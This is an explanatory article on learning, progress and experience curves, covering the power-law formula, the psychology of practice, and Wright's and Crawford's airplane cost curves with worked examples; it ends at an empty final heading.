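# Learning curves, progress curves and experience curves: how the three terms differ and how their models were developed

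## What these curves plot and the arithmetic they share

When people make the same thing repeatedly, each unit usually takes less time and money than the ones before it. Learning curves, progress curves and experience curves all plot this fall, with accumulated practice or production on the horizontal axis. This is the number of times someone has done a task, or the total number of units a producer has made since it started (its cumulative output). The curves differ in who gains the experience and in what falls. A learning curve, in the narrow sense, shows a person or work group getting quicker or more accurate at a task. A progress curve shows a plant or firm needing fewer labour hours, or less money, for each unit of one product. An experience curve shows the total cost of a product, or its price, falling as a firm or a whole industry makes more of it.

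| Term | Whose experience | What falls | Typical use | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | A person or work group | Time or errors per repetition | Training, setting work standards | A new barista needs four minutes for the first cappuccino and one minute for the two-hundredth |
| Progress curve | A plant or firm making one product | Labour hours or cost per unit | Bidding for contracts, planning staff and deliveries | A boatyard spends far fewer hours on the twentieth boat of a design than on the second |
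| Experience curve | A firm or a whole industry | Total unit cost, or price | Business strategy, forecasts of technology costs | Solar panels get cheaper as the world's factories turn out more of them |

Actual usage is looser than the distinctions in the table. Loerch (2001) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Learning curves* that writers often use the three terms interchangeably. In conversation, "learning curve" tends to cover them all.

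### The power law

The usual formula for all three is a power law, a relation in which each doubling of one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor:

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of the unit, counting from the start of production. C(x) is what that unit takes, in hours or in money, C1 is what the first unit takes, and b is a positive number that sets the speed of the fall. To see what a doubling does, put 2x in place of x and divide by the original:

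C(2x) / C(x) = [C1 · (2x)^(−b)] / [C1 · x^(−b)] = 2^(−b)

Both C1 and x cancel, so for a given b, the proportional fall in cost is the same for any product, whether the producer is going from one unit to two or from a million to two million. The progress ratio, 2^(−b), is the share of the cost that remains after a doubling. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the proportional fall. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to spread investment over competing technologies, defines both terms this way.

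The terms are used inconsistently. An "80 percent curve" has a progress ratio of 0.80 and a learning rate of 20 percent, but older writers often apply the word "learning" to the 80 percent. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives 80 percent as the rate of learning in aircraft assembly. A learning rate of 20 percent describes the size of a measured fall and does not show that learning caused it.

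For example, the first unit on an 80 percent curve might need 100 hours. Since 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, b is −log 0.8 / log 2, or about 0.322.

| Unit | Hours for that unit | Hours saved since the row above | Further units needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 4 |
| 16 | 41.0 | 10.2 | 8 |

The formula also gives the hours for units between the doublings. Unit 3 takes 100 × 3^(−0.322), or about 70 hours, and unit 10 takes about 48. The figure for unit 10 agrees with Hirschmann's remark that in airframe manufacture the tenth plane needed less than half the labour of the first.

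Two terms in the formula are easy to misread. Analysts fit a line to the data they have and read C1 off at x = 1, so C1 is often not the cost of any real first unit. C(x) can stand either for the cost of unit x alone, as it does in the table, or for the average cost of all units up to x. Ahern and Ritschel (2025), writing on aircraft costs, note that the mathematics is the same in both cases and only the meaning of the variables changes.

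*Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (International Energy Agency, 2000) summarises solar module prices from 1976 to 1992 with two fitted numbers, C1 = 32 dollars per watt (the price at one megawatt of cumulative sales) and b = 0.29. By 1992 manufacturers had sold 340 megawatts in all. The formula gives 32 × 340^(−0.29), or 5.9 dollars per watt, which is the price the book reports for that year. The progress ratio is 2^(−0.29), about 0.82. These prices are too old to indicate what a module costs now.

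### Why the line is straight and why progress seems to slow

On an ordinary chart the 80 percent curve drops sharply and then trails off. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log C(x) = log C1 − b · log x

and that is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as wide as the step from 100 to 200. Every doubling moves the line the same distance to the right and every 20 percent fall moves it the same distance down. Hirschmann's practical reason for preferring this chart was that a straight line is easier to draw and to use for prediction. It also makes departures from the pattern easy to spot, because they show up as bends.

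But the straight line can make later gains look easier to achieve than they are, because each doubling takes as many units as the producer has made so far. Going from unit 1 to unit 2 takes one more unit, while going from unit 512 to unit 1,024 takes 512 more. On the 80 percent curve above, those 512 units reduce the time per unit by less than three hours, from 13.4 to 10.7. In the solar case, the same 18 percent fall in price took one extra megawatt at the start and 100 extra megawatts later on. For conventional coal power plants, the IEA estimated that doubling the cumulative total might take about 1,000 gigawatts, so the effect would hardly be noticeable in a stable market.

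Improvement also seems to slow over calendar time because, at a steady production rate, each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. A workshop that makes 100 units every month doubles its first month's total by the end of month 2, then doubles it again by the end of months 4, 8 and 16. Its manager may well conclude that improvement has run out, even though the workshop is still moving down the same line.

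The percentages are also confusing because a lower progress ratio means faster improvement. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the eighth takes 34 hours on a 70 percent curve and 73 hours on a 90 percent curve. The 70 percent curve is steeper, so a steep curve means fast improvement. People who complain that a new job has "a steep learning curve" mean the opposite, because they are picturing a hill to climb.

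### Total output and the rate of output

Cumulative output is easy to confuse with output per month, but they suggest different explanations for a falling cost. Suppose two factories make the same bicycle frame. Northside has made 100 frames a month for five years, and Southside has made 1,000 a month for six months, so both have a cumulative output of 6,000 frames.

If cost depended only on accumulated experience, a frame would now cost the same in both places. But Southside buys ten times as much tubing each month and spreads its rent over ten times as many frames, so its frames may well be cheaper. That advantage is an economy of scale. According to Way and colleagues, economies of scale depend on current production, while experience effects depend on cumulative production. Southside could have had its scale advantage in its first month of full production, but Northside took five years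 to accumulate its experience.

Cost analysts can put both effects into one equation. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, publishes guidance on how to do it, and in GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* the formula gains a second term for the rate of production, Q. In the notation used above it becomes

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b) · Q^(−r)

where r does for the rate what b does for the running total. If cost falls by 10 percent each time the monthly rate doubles, r is about 0.152. Southside's tenfold rate then multiplies its cost by 10^(−0.152), which is 0.70, so its frames cost 30 percent less than Northside's with no difference in experience at all. The effect can also go the other way. A plant that pushes past its normal capacity pays for overtime, new equipment, hiring and training, and GAO warns that unit costs then rise with the rate.

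The example is artificially simple. If both factories run for another six months, Northside will have made 6,600 frames and Southside 12,000. Southside will then lead in both rate and total output, so we can't tell which of the two lowered its cost. Most real data have this problem. In *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber, Mishina points out that cumulative output is the rate added up over time. When the rate is climbing, as it is in most of the data researchers have used, the two rise together and statistics alone can barely separate their effects.

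The bomber plant is a useful case because its production rate eventually fell. Monthly deliveries rose from five in September 1941 to 362 in March 1944, and Boeing then began converting the plant to a newer aircraft. Labour hours per plane kept falling until August 1944, when they reached 15,316, but were back up to 21,357 by December. Cumulative output cannot fall, so a power law in cumulative output alone cannot produce that rise. Something else was clearly affecting the hours, though not necessarily the lower production rate, since the conversion was disrupting the plant at the same time.

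The IEA chose not to separate the two effects and accepted that its experience curves may include some economies of scale. This does little harm when describing the past, but it matters more for forecasting, according to its book, because savings from scale will probably run out at some size of plant.

### Labour hours, cost and price

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one. Wages and inflation do not affect direct labour hours (the hours people spend working on the product itself). But these hours leave out a great deal, and a firm can cut them simply by spending money on something else. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) retells a case of two competing manufacturers with almost identical overall costs. One used many hours of expensive labour and few tools, while the other spent heavily on tooling and used about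 a fifth less labour. A chart of labour hours would have made the second look far more efficient, despite the similar costs.

Total cost includes materials, machines and overheads, which need not fall along with labour. Suppose the first unit of a product costs 100 dollars, 40 for labour and 60 for materials. If labour cost follows an 80 percent curve and material cost stays constant, the second unit costs 32 + 60 = 92 dollars, the fourth 85.60 and the eighth 80.48. Labour cost falls by 20 percent at each doubling, but total cost falls by 8 percent, then 7, then 6. On logarithmic axes, total cost plots as a curve that flattens towards 60 dollars, rather than as a straight line.

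The cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States has behaved a little like this. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) broke down that cost from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. They concluded that even if construction started getting cheaper again, the price of coal would eventually set a fluctuating lower limit on the cost of the electricity.

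Recorded costs can also change for reasons unrelated to production. In *The Experience Curve*, an article for the Boston Consulting Group, which named the experience curve, Bruce Henderson warns that an apparent change in cost may come from whether a company books an outlay as a current expense or as a capital investment. Inflation can also distort the curve. Hirschmann found that the construction cost of a type of oil-refinery unit between 1942 and 1955 followed an 80 percent curve in constant dollars, but a 94 percent curve in the dollars that builders actually paid.

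Price is different again, because it includes the seller's profit or loss. The price the government paid Boeing for a B-17 fell 40 percent, from $242,200 for the first plane of the main production version to $144,824 for the last. Labour hours per plane fell 89 percent from September 1941 to their low point in 1944. Mishina notes that materials make up most of the cost of an airplane, and the later planes were also much improved, so the two figures do not conflict. Prices alone would still greatly understate the fall in labour hours.

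Firms seldom publish their costs, so outsiders often have only prices to work with. The IEA repeats the Boston Consulting Group's account of how price and cost change over the life of a new product. The first producer sells below cost to open up the market. Its costs then fall below its price, and it keeps the price high while higher-cost rivals enter. During this stage the price typically follows a curve of 90 percent or more. Once the rivals' costs have also fallen, competition causes a shakeout, in which the price drops for a while on a curve of around 60 percent, faster than any producer's costs. Only after the shakeout do price and cost settle into parallel lines with the same progress ratio. An analyst who mistakes a line fitted only to shakeout prices for a cost curve will overestimate how fast costs will fall.

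## The learning curve as the effect of practice on one person

The learning curve in its narrow sense began in psychology, with one person repeating one task. As the person improves, the curve falls if the vertical axis shows time or errors, and rises if it shows speed or the number of correct answers. The horizontal axis shows repetitions, or sometimes weeks of training. Even for a single learner, psychologists have argued about the curve's shape for decades.

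### The early experiments

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made some of the first measurements of the effect of practice, using himself as the only subject. He counted how many times he had to go through lists of nonsense syllables before he could recite them without a mistake (Ebbinghaus, *Memory*, 1885). In one experiment he learned nine lists of twelve syllables and then relearned them at the same hour on each of the next five days. Over the six days, the nine lists together took 158, 109, 75, 56, 37 and 31 repetitions.

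Ebbinghaus could find no simple formula for these counts, but he noticed that each day's saving was a roughly constant fraction of the one before, about 0.6 for the twelve-syllable lists and 0.5 for lists of 24. Savings that shrink this way produce an exponential curve, in which each round of practice brings the same share of the remaining improvement. A power law fits his numbers less well. If both curves are drawn through the first and last days, the power law predicts 84 repetitions on the second day and a constant percentage fall per day predicts 114, much closer to the actual 109. But these are six points from one man, and Ebbinghaus doubted that his rule would survive further research.

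He also found that 38 repetitions of a list spread over three days prepared him for the next day about as well as 68 repetitions on a single day. So even in this very simple case, performance depended on the timing of practice as well as the number of repetitions.

In papers published in 1897 and 1899, William Bryan and Noble Harter tracked how many letters a minute student telegraph operators could send and receive as they trained. Receiving speed rose quickly, slowed down, and then stayed level for weeks, on what they called a plateau, before rising again. To explain this, they proposed that a learner has to master letters, then words, then phrases, and cannot speed up much at one level until the level below has become automatic.

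Later psychologists were less sure that plateaus are part of learning. *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting* (Billon, 1960) lists their explanations, which included lost motivation, poor teaching and a change of method. If a worker changes method, the apparent plateau is the end of one learning curve and the start of another. Billon also describes a 1951 study by J. C. Taylor of people learning twelve sewing jobs, which took between 7 and 27 weeks to master. Once Taylor allowed for the different learning times and final speeds, the curves had almost the same shape. Many learners quit while on a plateau, and the experienced workers were using a different method from the one the learners were practising. This is consistent with *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), which notes that plateaus tend to disappear in experiments where people can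 rest and are told the best strategy from the start.

Thurstone (1919), in *The Learning Curve Equation*, fitted a formula with a ceiling to the progress of students learning to type:

Y = L · (X + P) / (X + P + R)

Y is typing speed, X is the practice since measurement began, and P is a credit for practice before that. L is the speed the student would eventually approach. R sets how long this takes, since the student reaches half of L when X + P equals R. Stake, in a later monograph on measuring learning ability, calls this curve the Thurstone rational hyperbola. It looks unrelated to the power law, but it isn't. Turning both sides upside down gives the time per word instead of words per minute:

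1/Y = 1/L + (R/L) · (X + P)^(−1)

This is a power law with an exponent of one, added to a minimum time. A learning curve's family can therefore depend on whether the researcher plots speed or time.

### The power law of practice

The plain power law seems to have first appeared in a 1926 experiment by George Snoddy, whose subjects traced a maze that they could see only in a mirror. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom identify this experiment as the first in the opening chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). Their first example of a straight line is a plot of one of Snoddy's subjects' performance against the trial number, with both axes logarithmic.

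Edward Crossman's 1959 study covered far more practice than a laboratory experiment can. Operators of a cigar-making machine kept getting faster for about two years and some three million cigars. By then they were close to the machine's shortest possible cycle, so the machine, rather than their ability to learn, may have set the limit.

Newell and Rosenbloom made a much larger claim. In their view the time T that a task takes on trial N follows

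T = B · N^(−α)

for practice of every kind, from hand-eye coordination to solving problems. This is the unit-cost formula with trials in place of units, B in place of C1 and α in place of b. They restricted it to performance time with accuracy held roughly constant, because people can always go faster by making more mistakes. Their evidence came from 15 experiments. After they averaged each data set over its participants, a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15.

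To compare the two forms fairly, researchers usually add a minimum time A that no amount of practice can remove:

power: T = A + B · N^(−r)

exponential: T = A + B · e^(−rN)

Each trial closes the same share of the remaining gap above A on the exponential, but a share of roughly r/N on the power law, so the hundredth trial closes a tenth of the share that the tenth trial did. A theory of the power law has to explain why learners close a steadily smaller share of the remaining gap as they practise.

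Newell and Rosenbloom explained the effect of practice by chunking, the joining of small familiar patterns into larger ones that a person can handle in a single step. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) applied this explanation to an experiment by Robert Seibel. Seibel's subjects faced ten lights and ten buttons, and on each trial they pressed the buttons that matched the lights that were on. There were 1,023 possible patterns with at least one light on. Response times followed a power law for more than 75,000 trials.

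A beginner deals with each light separately. When two patterns follow one another within a trial, the learner may store them as one chunk, and can later combine chunks into bigger ones. Processing a chunk takes less time than processing its parts. In Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation, a trial took 13 computing cycles plus 31 for every pattern handled. Five lit lights would take 168 cycles if handled singly, 75 as a pair and a group of three, and 44 as one chunk.

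Learners form chunks at a constant average rate, but their improvement slows because large patterns recur in the task less often than small ones. A particular on-off setting of two lights appears on about one trial in four, a particular setting of five lights on about one in 32, and a particular pattern of all ten on one in 1,023. Later chunks cover larger patterns, so they save time on far fewer trials than early ones.

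A simulated run of 72,633 trials gave a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. This shows that chunking can produce a power law, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Rosenbloom and Newell set the chance of learning at one in a hundred, because a simulation that stored a chunk at every opportunity would have mastered all the patterns in about four passes through the set. They also used a faster approximation of their model for the long run, and ran the full model successfully on only nine trials, with five lights.

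### How averaging can create a power law

In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the power law appeared largely because most psychologists had averaged their data over participants before fitting a curve. If each person's learning follows an exponential curve but at a different rate, the average can look like a power law.

Suppose two people each start 100 seconds above their best possible time. The fast learner closes 70 percent of the remaining gap on every trial, and the slow learner closes 10 percent. Both curves are exactly exponential.

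| Trial | Fast learner's gap (seconds) | Slow learner's gap (seconds) | Average gap (seconds) | Average as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 72.9 | 37.8 | 63% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 47.8 | 23.9 | 63% |
| 16 | 0.00 | 20.6 | 10.3 | 43% |

Over the first three doublings, the average falls to about 62 percent of its previous value each time, which is very nearly the constant ratio a power law requires. Neither learner follows this pattern individually. The slow learner's gap falls to 90 percent of its previous value at the first doubling, 81 percent at the second and 66 percent at the third. The average slows down because both learners contribute to its early fall, but after a few trials the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. By trial 16 the average no longer resembles a power law, since only the slow learner is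 still improving. With many learners and a wide spread of rates, the resemblance can last much longer.

Averaging over different items, such as easy and hard sums, can have the same effect within one person's results. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort therefore fitted curves separately to each participant's results in each condition. Across 17 data sets, including visual search, counting, mental arithmetic and motor learning, the exponential fitted better in most cases.

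One possible reply was that the exponential had won only because it is the more flexible formula, and flexible formulas tend to fit anything better. Another was that many people start slowly, which counts especially against a power law because it has its steepest fall right at the beginning. Evans and colleagues tested both possibilities on the same 17 data sets. They scored each formula by an estimate of how well it would predict new data, and they gave both forms an optional slow start. Their delayed exponential is

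T = A + B · (τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rN))

where τ sets the length of the delay and τ = 0 gives back the ordinary exponential. Some version of the exponential won in 15 of the 17 data sets, and in 11 of those it was the delayed version. A delayed power law won the other two, both in mental arithmetic. The standard power law never won.

The fitted values were also evidence against the power law. For one person in a motor-learning experiment, the exponential gave times of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after long practice. The power law gave 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, both of which Evans and colleagues considered implausible.

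This is strong evidence about individuals, but it is not an independent check, because all three critics from 2000 were among the later paper's four authors. The new formula also does not cover everything. In another set of arithmetic data, most practice series contained a sudden jump, as if the person had stopped calculating and begun to remember the answer. About half of all the series also showed occasional returns to the slow method, and the delayed exponential did not describe those adequately. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), which followed a simple assembly task over a long period, found slumps and breakthroughs that any smooth curve would miss. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the worker's skill level and the surroundings in which the worker had to use that skill.

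### From one worker to a factory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many trials each person does, so getting faster cannot lead to more practice, whereas a firm whose costs fall may sell more and therefore produce more. The experimenter also keeps the task and equipment the same and schedules rest breaks to limit fatigue, so practice is the obvious explanation for the improvement.

The experiments give good reason to expect that a worker who repeats a job will get faster, with large gains early on and small ones later. But a manager cannot use them to predict how far a plant's labour hours will fall, because the plant's cumulative output does not measure any one worker's practice. If half the staff leave, cumulative output stays the same, but their replacements begin near the start of their own curves. In long production runs, by contrast, Billon noted that factories went on saving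 hours after thousands of units, although most of the writers he reviewed expected an individual's output to level off after a certain time on the job. He concluded that workers' learning explains much of the early fall in hours, and that further reductions depend on management.

The dispute over the exponential doesn't carry over directly to plants either. A plant's labour hours are a total over many jobs and many workers, some of whom learn faster than others. Even if every worker learned exponentially, the total could follow something close to a power law. Someone forecasting the plant's hours needs the shape of the total, but could infer little from it about how any one person learns.

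Psychologists and cost analysts seem to have developed their curves largely separately. By 1960 the connection was familiar, and Billon began his history of the industrial curve with Bryan's telegraph studies. But he called "learning curve" a misnomer for factories, because psychologists had been using the term for something else for decades. The formulas also suggest separate origins. According to Newell and Rosenbloom, the line of psychological work that ran from Thurstone considered only exponential, hyperbolic and logistic (S-shaped) curves. A factory analyst who borrowed from it would not have found the power law that Wright published for airplane costs in 1936. Snoddy's experiment had produced a power law ten years earlier, but it was not widely known even among people who studied skilled work, since J. R. de Jong rediscovered the same law independently in 1957.

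## Wright's airplane costs and the two ways of fitting a curve to them

T. P. Wright, an aircraft engineer, wanted to know how much cheaper an airplane would become if a factory built more of them. In the mid-1920s, people in the industry were discussing whether mass production could make airplanes affordable for private owners. Mishina, who describes Wright as director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, thinks the example of the car industry and the dream of a family airplane inspired him. Wright published his answer in February 1936 in the paper "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes".

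By then Wright had been collecting figures for fourteen years. In a passage that Billon quotes, he recalls starting in 1922 with a curve through two or three points, taken from building the same model in different quantities. He used this first curve, which covered only labour, for estimates and corrected it as more data came in.

Two points cannot test a power law, because some power law will always fit both. Any test therefore depended on the later data, which were few. According to Mishina, one of Wright's cases covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40, or about seven and five doublings. *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves* (Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) describes the figures as production costs from the First World War, but by Wright's own account he kept adding to them long after 1922.

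Wright labelled his horizontal axis N, for the airplane's place in the production sequence. Later writers read this as cumulative output and built theories of experience on it. Mishina suspects that Wright may not have cared whether he was plotting cumulative output or the rate of production. Airplanes took so long to build, and customers ordered so few, that measuring monthly output sensibly would have meant counting fractions of an airplane. Mishina also finds no deeper reason for the power law than that it made calculation easy and, later, fit the data well, and theories to justify it came afterwards.

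### Labour, material and overhead

Besides quantity, Wright discussed how the design, the tooling, changes made during production and the size of the airplane affect cost. A large airplane, for instance, does not have proportionately more parts than a small one, and its parts are easier to handle. His result for quantity assumed that the builder made no major changes during production.

Wright found an exponent of 0.322 for labour, which gives an 80 percent curve. Material also became cheaper, but much more slowly, with raw material following a 95 percent curve. Purchased parts followed a somewhat steeper curve, which Wright attributed to the larger amount of labour in them. Part of the saving on material came from reducing waste, which fell from 25 or 30 percent of the cost of purchased material in runs of 25 to 50 airplanes to 20 percent in a run of 100. Wright also credited more efficient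 cutting and more economical buying. Billon was surprised at how little later writers did with the material curve. Wright found that overhead per airplane fell as well.

Because labour and material costs fell at such different rates, their sum could not be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Colasuonno reports that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, and infers that Wright saw it as four straight segments. Wright's data ended before 150 airplanes, so the bends at 1,000 and 10,000 must have been extrapolations. Later writers named a single straight line for total cost after Wright, but the curve he drew was more complicated. Researchers, including Asher (1956) in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, later tested whether even labour cost followed a straight line.

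### Wright's explanations and Adam Smith's

Wright gave several reasons why an airplane should take less labour as more are built. Workers become more proficient, and fewer changes confuse them. The time needed to set up machines and fixtures (devices that hold a part in place) is spread over more units. With more tooling and standard procedures, the factory can also use less-skilled workers. Billon's version of the list omits the reduction in changes and counts the labour saved by better tools as a separate reason.

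Mishina points out that Adam Smith had covered nearly all of this in 1776, in explaining why a pin factory was so productive. Ten workers, who divided about eighteen operations among them, made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that a worker alone could not have made 20. The two lists line up roughly like this:

| Smith on the division of labour | Wright on the quantity of airplanes |
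|---|---|
| Each worker becomes more dexterous | Each worker becomes more proficient |
| Workers lose less time passing from one kind of work to another | Fewer changes disconcert the workers, and set-up time is spread over more units |
| Machines make the work easier and let one person do the work of many | Tooling and standard procedures let less skilled people do the work |

Mishina calls the match between Wright's causes and Smith's almost perfect, which slightly overstates it. Smith's machines reduce the labour needed, whereas hiring less skilled workers lowers the wage per hour and need not reduce the hours. But the causes are still very similar, and Smith used his to explain the advantage of a large output per day. If the same causes account for Wright's curve, it may be measuring economies of scale.

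Set-up time shows the problem most clearly. If mechanics need 40 hours to prepare the machines for a part, and each part then takes 10 hours to make, the average is 14 hours per part in a run of 10 and 10.4 in a run of 100. This drop involves no learning, because the factory could have reached the lower figure on its first order if the customer had asked for 100. Wright's earliest points compared different quantities of the same model, so his measurements could easily have included a saving of this kind.

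Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, makes the same objection to most of the list. Thompson counts three explanations in Wright's paper and finds that only one, presumably the workers' proficiency, is clearly organisational learning. The other two fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. Thompson also notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The name has made the paper look like stronger evidence for learning than Wright claimed.

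### Earlier users of the curve

Wright was the first to make the relation widely known, but probably not the first to use it. According to Thompson, the idea that an organisation might have a learning curve was prominent in military procurement and scheduling at least a decade before 1936.

Leslie McDill, commanding officer at McCook Field, an Army air base near Dayton, Ohio, is usually the person named as having found the curve before Wright published it. Billon found two writers who credited him. Miguel Reguero dated the discovery to 1925, while Max Stupar wrote that McDill studied airplane costs in about 1932 and found that doubling the quantity cut the average labour per airplane to 80 percent of its previous level. Neither named a source, and McDill published nothing on the subject, so Billon doubted that anyone would ever learn what he had contributed. Hirschmann also gives the 1925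 date, but qualifies it with "reportedly". If Stupar's date is right, McDill studied the costs only four years before Wright's paper appeared and ten years after Wright began his own work.

Others were studying the same question. In *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology*, Dutton, Thomas and Butler place the discovery in the airplane industry after the First World War. They cite a 1927 paper by Adolph Rohrbach on the economical production of all-metal airplanes, and mention oxygen and the electric light bulb as other cases of simultaneous discovery. Simultaneous discovery seems the most likely account here too, because anyone who had to price a second order for the same airplane would have noticed that it took less labour than the first and wanted a rule for how much less.

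### Wright's average and Crawford's unit

Wright's 80 percent referred to the cumulative average curve, which plots the average labour per airplane across all the airplanes built so far. The average for the first twenty airplanes should be 80 percent of the average for the first ten.

Some readers have taken Wright's curve to describe the cost of each individual airplane rather than the average cost. Mishina describes Wright as concerned with the cost of the Nth airplane, and Hirschmann states the 80 percent rule for individual airplanes, so that the eighth needs 80 percent of the labour of the fourth. Billon acknowledged the doubt in 1960 and answered it by quoting Wright's definition, which concerns "the average labor cost in any quantity" and leaves little room for the other reading.

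The rule for individual units, known as the unit curve, came from James R. Crawford, who wrote estimating manuals for the aircraft maker Lockheed. Crawford studied two hundred jobs in airframe production and concluded that the hours needed for an individual unit fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Ahern and colleagues date the unit curve to a 1947 study of wartime production, which the US Air Force had commissioned to check Wright's theory. Crawford used the word "learning" in the title of one manual, and meant by it that workers found a better approach and dropped wasted motions, rather than moving faster.

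Both men wrote the same equation, so the difference lies entirely in what the left-hand side stands for. Let A(x) be the average over the first x units, T(x) their total and U(x) the hours for unit x alone. Wright's form begins with the average:

A(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

Multiplying the average by the number of units gives the total, and subtracting the previous total gives the latest unit:

T(x) = x · A(x) = C1 · x^(1−b)

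U(x) = T(x) − T(x−1) = C1 · [x^(1−b) − (x−1)^(1−b)]

Crawford's form begins with the unit, and the total is then a sum:

U(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

T(x) = C1 · [1 + 2^(−b) + 3^(−b) + … + x^(−b)]

That sum has no equally short exact formula, so estimators have to add up the units or look up the answer in tables, such as those Crawford compiled in the 1950s.

With a first unit of 100 hours and an 80 percent curve, the two forms give these hours:

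| Units made | Wright: average so far | Wright: total | Wright: latest unit | Crawford: latest unit | Crawford: total | Crawford: average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 60 | 80 | 180 | 90 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 45.4 | 64 | 314.2 | 78.6 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 409.6 | 35.5 | 51.2 | 534.6 | 66.8 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 2,270.6 | 15.4 | 22.7 | 3,265.1 | 32.7 |

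The two curves differ from the second unit on. On Wright's curve, the first two units must average 80 hours, or 160 in total. The first takes 100, so the second can take only 60, compared with 80 on Crawford's curve. Wright's form requires a very large improvement at the start because the slow first unit stays in the average and later units must offset it.

### Why the lines become parallel

After the first few units the two forms behave much more alike. To see this for Wright's curve, write the previous total as

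T(x−1) = C1 · x^(1−b) · (1 − 1/x)^(1−b)

When x is large, 1/x is small, and the last factor is very nearly 1 − (1−b)/x. Subtracting this total from T(x) cancels the largest part of each and leaves

U(x) ≈ C1 · x^(1−b) · (1−b)/x = (1−b) · C1 · x^(−b) = (1−b) · A(x)

So the latest unit takes about 1 − b times the average, or 0.678 times for an 80 percent curve. The approximation is already very close at the hundredth unit in the table, where Wright's curve gives 15.4 hours against an average of 22.7, a ratio of 0.679.

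Crawford's curve approaches the same ratio more slowly. For large x, the total is close to C1 · x^(1−b)/(1−b). Dividing by x gives an average close to U(x)/(1−b), so the ratio of U(x) to the average is again close to 1−b. But the actual ratio is 0.766 at eight units and still 0.695 at 100.

Under either form, unit hours eventually become almost a constant multiple of average hours, so the two plot as nearly parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes. Only the early units distinguish the forms. In Wright's form, the average line is straight from the start, and the unit line drops steeply before it settles. Over the first three doublings of output, unit hours fall to 60, 76 and 78 percent of their value before each doubling. In Crawford's form, the unit line is straight and the average falls more gently at first, to 90, 87 and 85 percent over the same doublings.

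### What goes wrong when the forms are mixed

An estimator who hears "80 percent, first airplane 100 hours" and does not ask which form is meant can badly misjudge the labour needed. Crawford's form gives a total 31 percent higher than Wright's for eight airplanes and 44 percent higher for a hundred. As the number of airplanes grows, the ratio of Crawford's total to Wright's approaches 1/(1−b), which is 1.47 on an 80 percent curve. This limit depends strongly on the slope, rising from 1.18 on a 90 percent curve to more than 2 on a 70 percent curve.

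A correctly estimated slope can cause the same trouble less obviously. Suppose a factory follows Crawford's 80 percent curve, but an analyst knows only that the first airplane took 100 hours and the first eight averaged 66.8. Fitting Wright's form to those two figures gives a slope of 87.4 percent, since three doublings at 0.874 leave 0.668. If a colleague then puts 87.4 percent into Crawford's form, the estimate is 624 hours for the first eight airplanes, which actually take 535, and 41 hours for the hundredth, which takes 23.

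The opposite mistake produces a bid that is too low. If a factory follows Wright's 80 percent curve and its first airplane takes 100 hours, the eighth takes 35.5. Fitting Crawford's form to those two airplanes gives a slope of 71 percent. A contractor who then used 71 percent as the slope of the average would predict 284 hours for all eight airplanes. The actual total is 410, so the bid would leave out almost a third of the labour.

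Late in a long production run, both forms give nearly the same slope, so the problem is hard to see in data from that stage. An analyst can get the slope right and still mistake the average cost of all units so far for the cost of the next one. On an 80 percent curve, this mistake overstates the next unit's cost by about 47 percent.

The choice of form also affects how the data look, because a cumulative average responds very little to the latest unit. If a strike doubled the hours for the hundredth airplane on Wright's curve, from 15.4 to 30.8, the average would rise by less than 1 percent. Plots of cumulative averages therefore look smoother than plots of the hours for each airplane, and a good fit to them is weaker evidence than it seems.

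On the other hand, averages suit the records that factories keep. Airframe makers have generally recorded labour by the lot, or batch, of airplanes, and Wright's form needs only the running total of hours and the number of airplanes built. To use Crawford's form, an analyst has to decide which unit in the lot the lot's average represents. Early in production, when the curve is steep, that unit comes before the middle of the lot. For the first eight airplanes on Crawford's 80 percent curve, the average of 66.8 hours belongs at about unit 3.5, one unit before the midpoint of 4.5.

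### The form in use now

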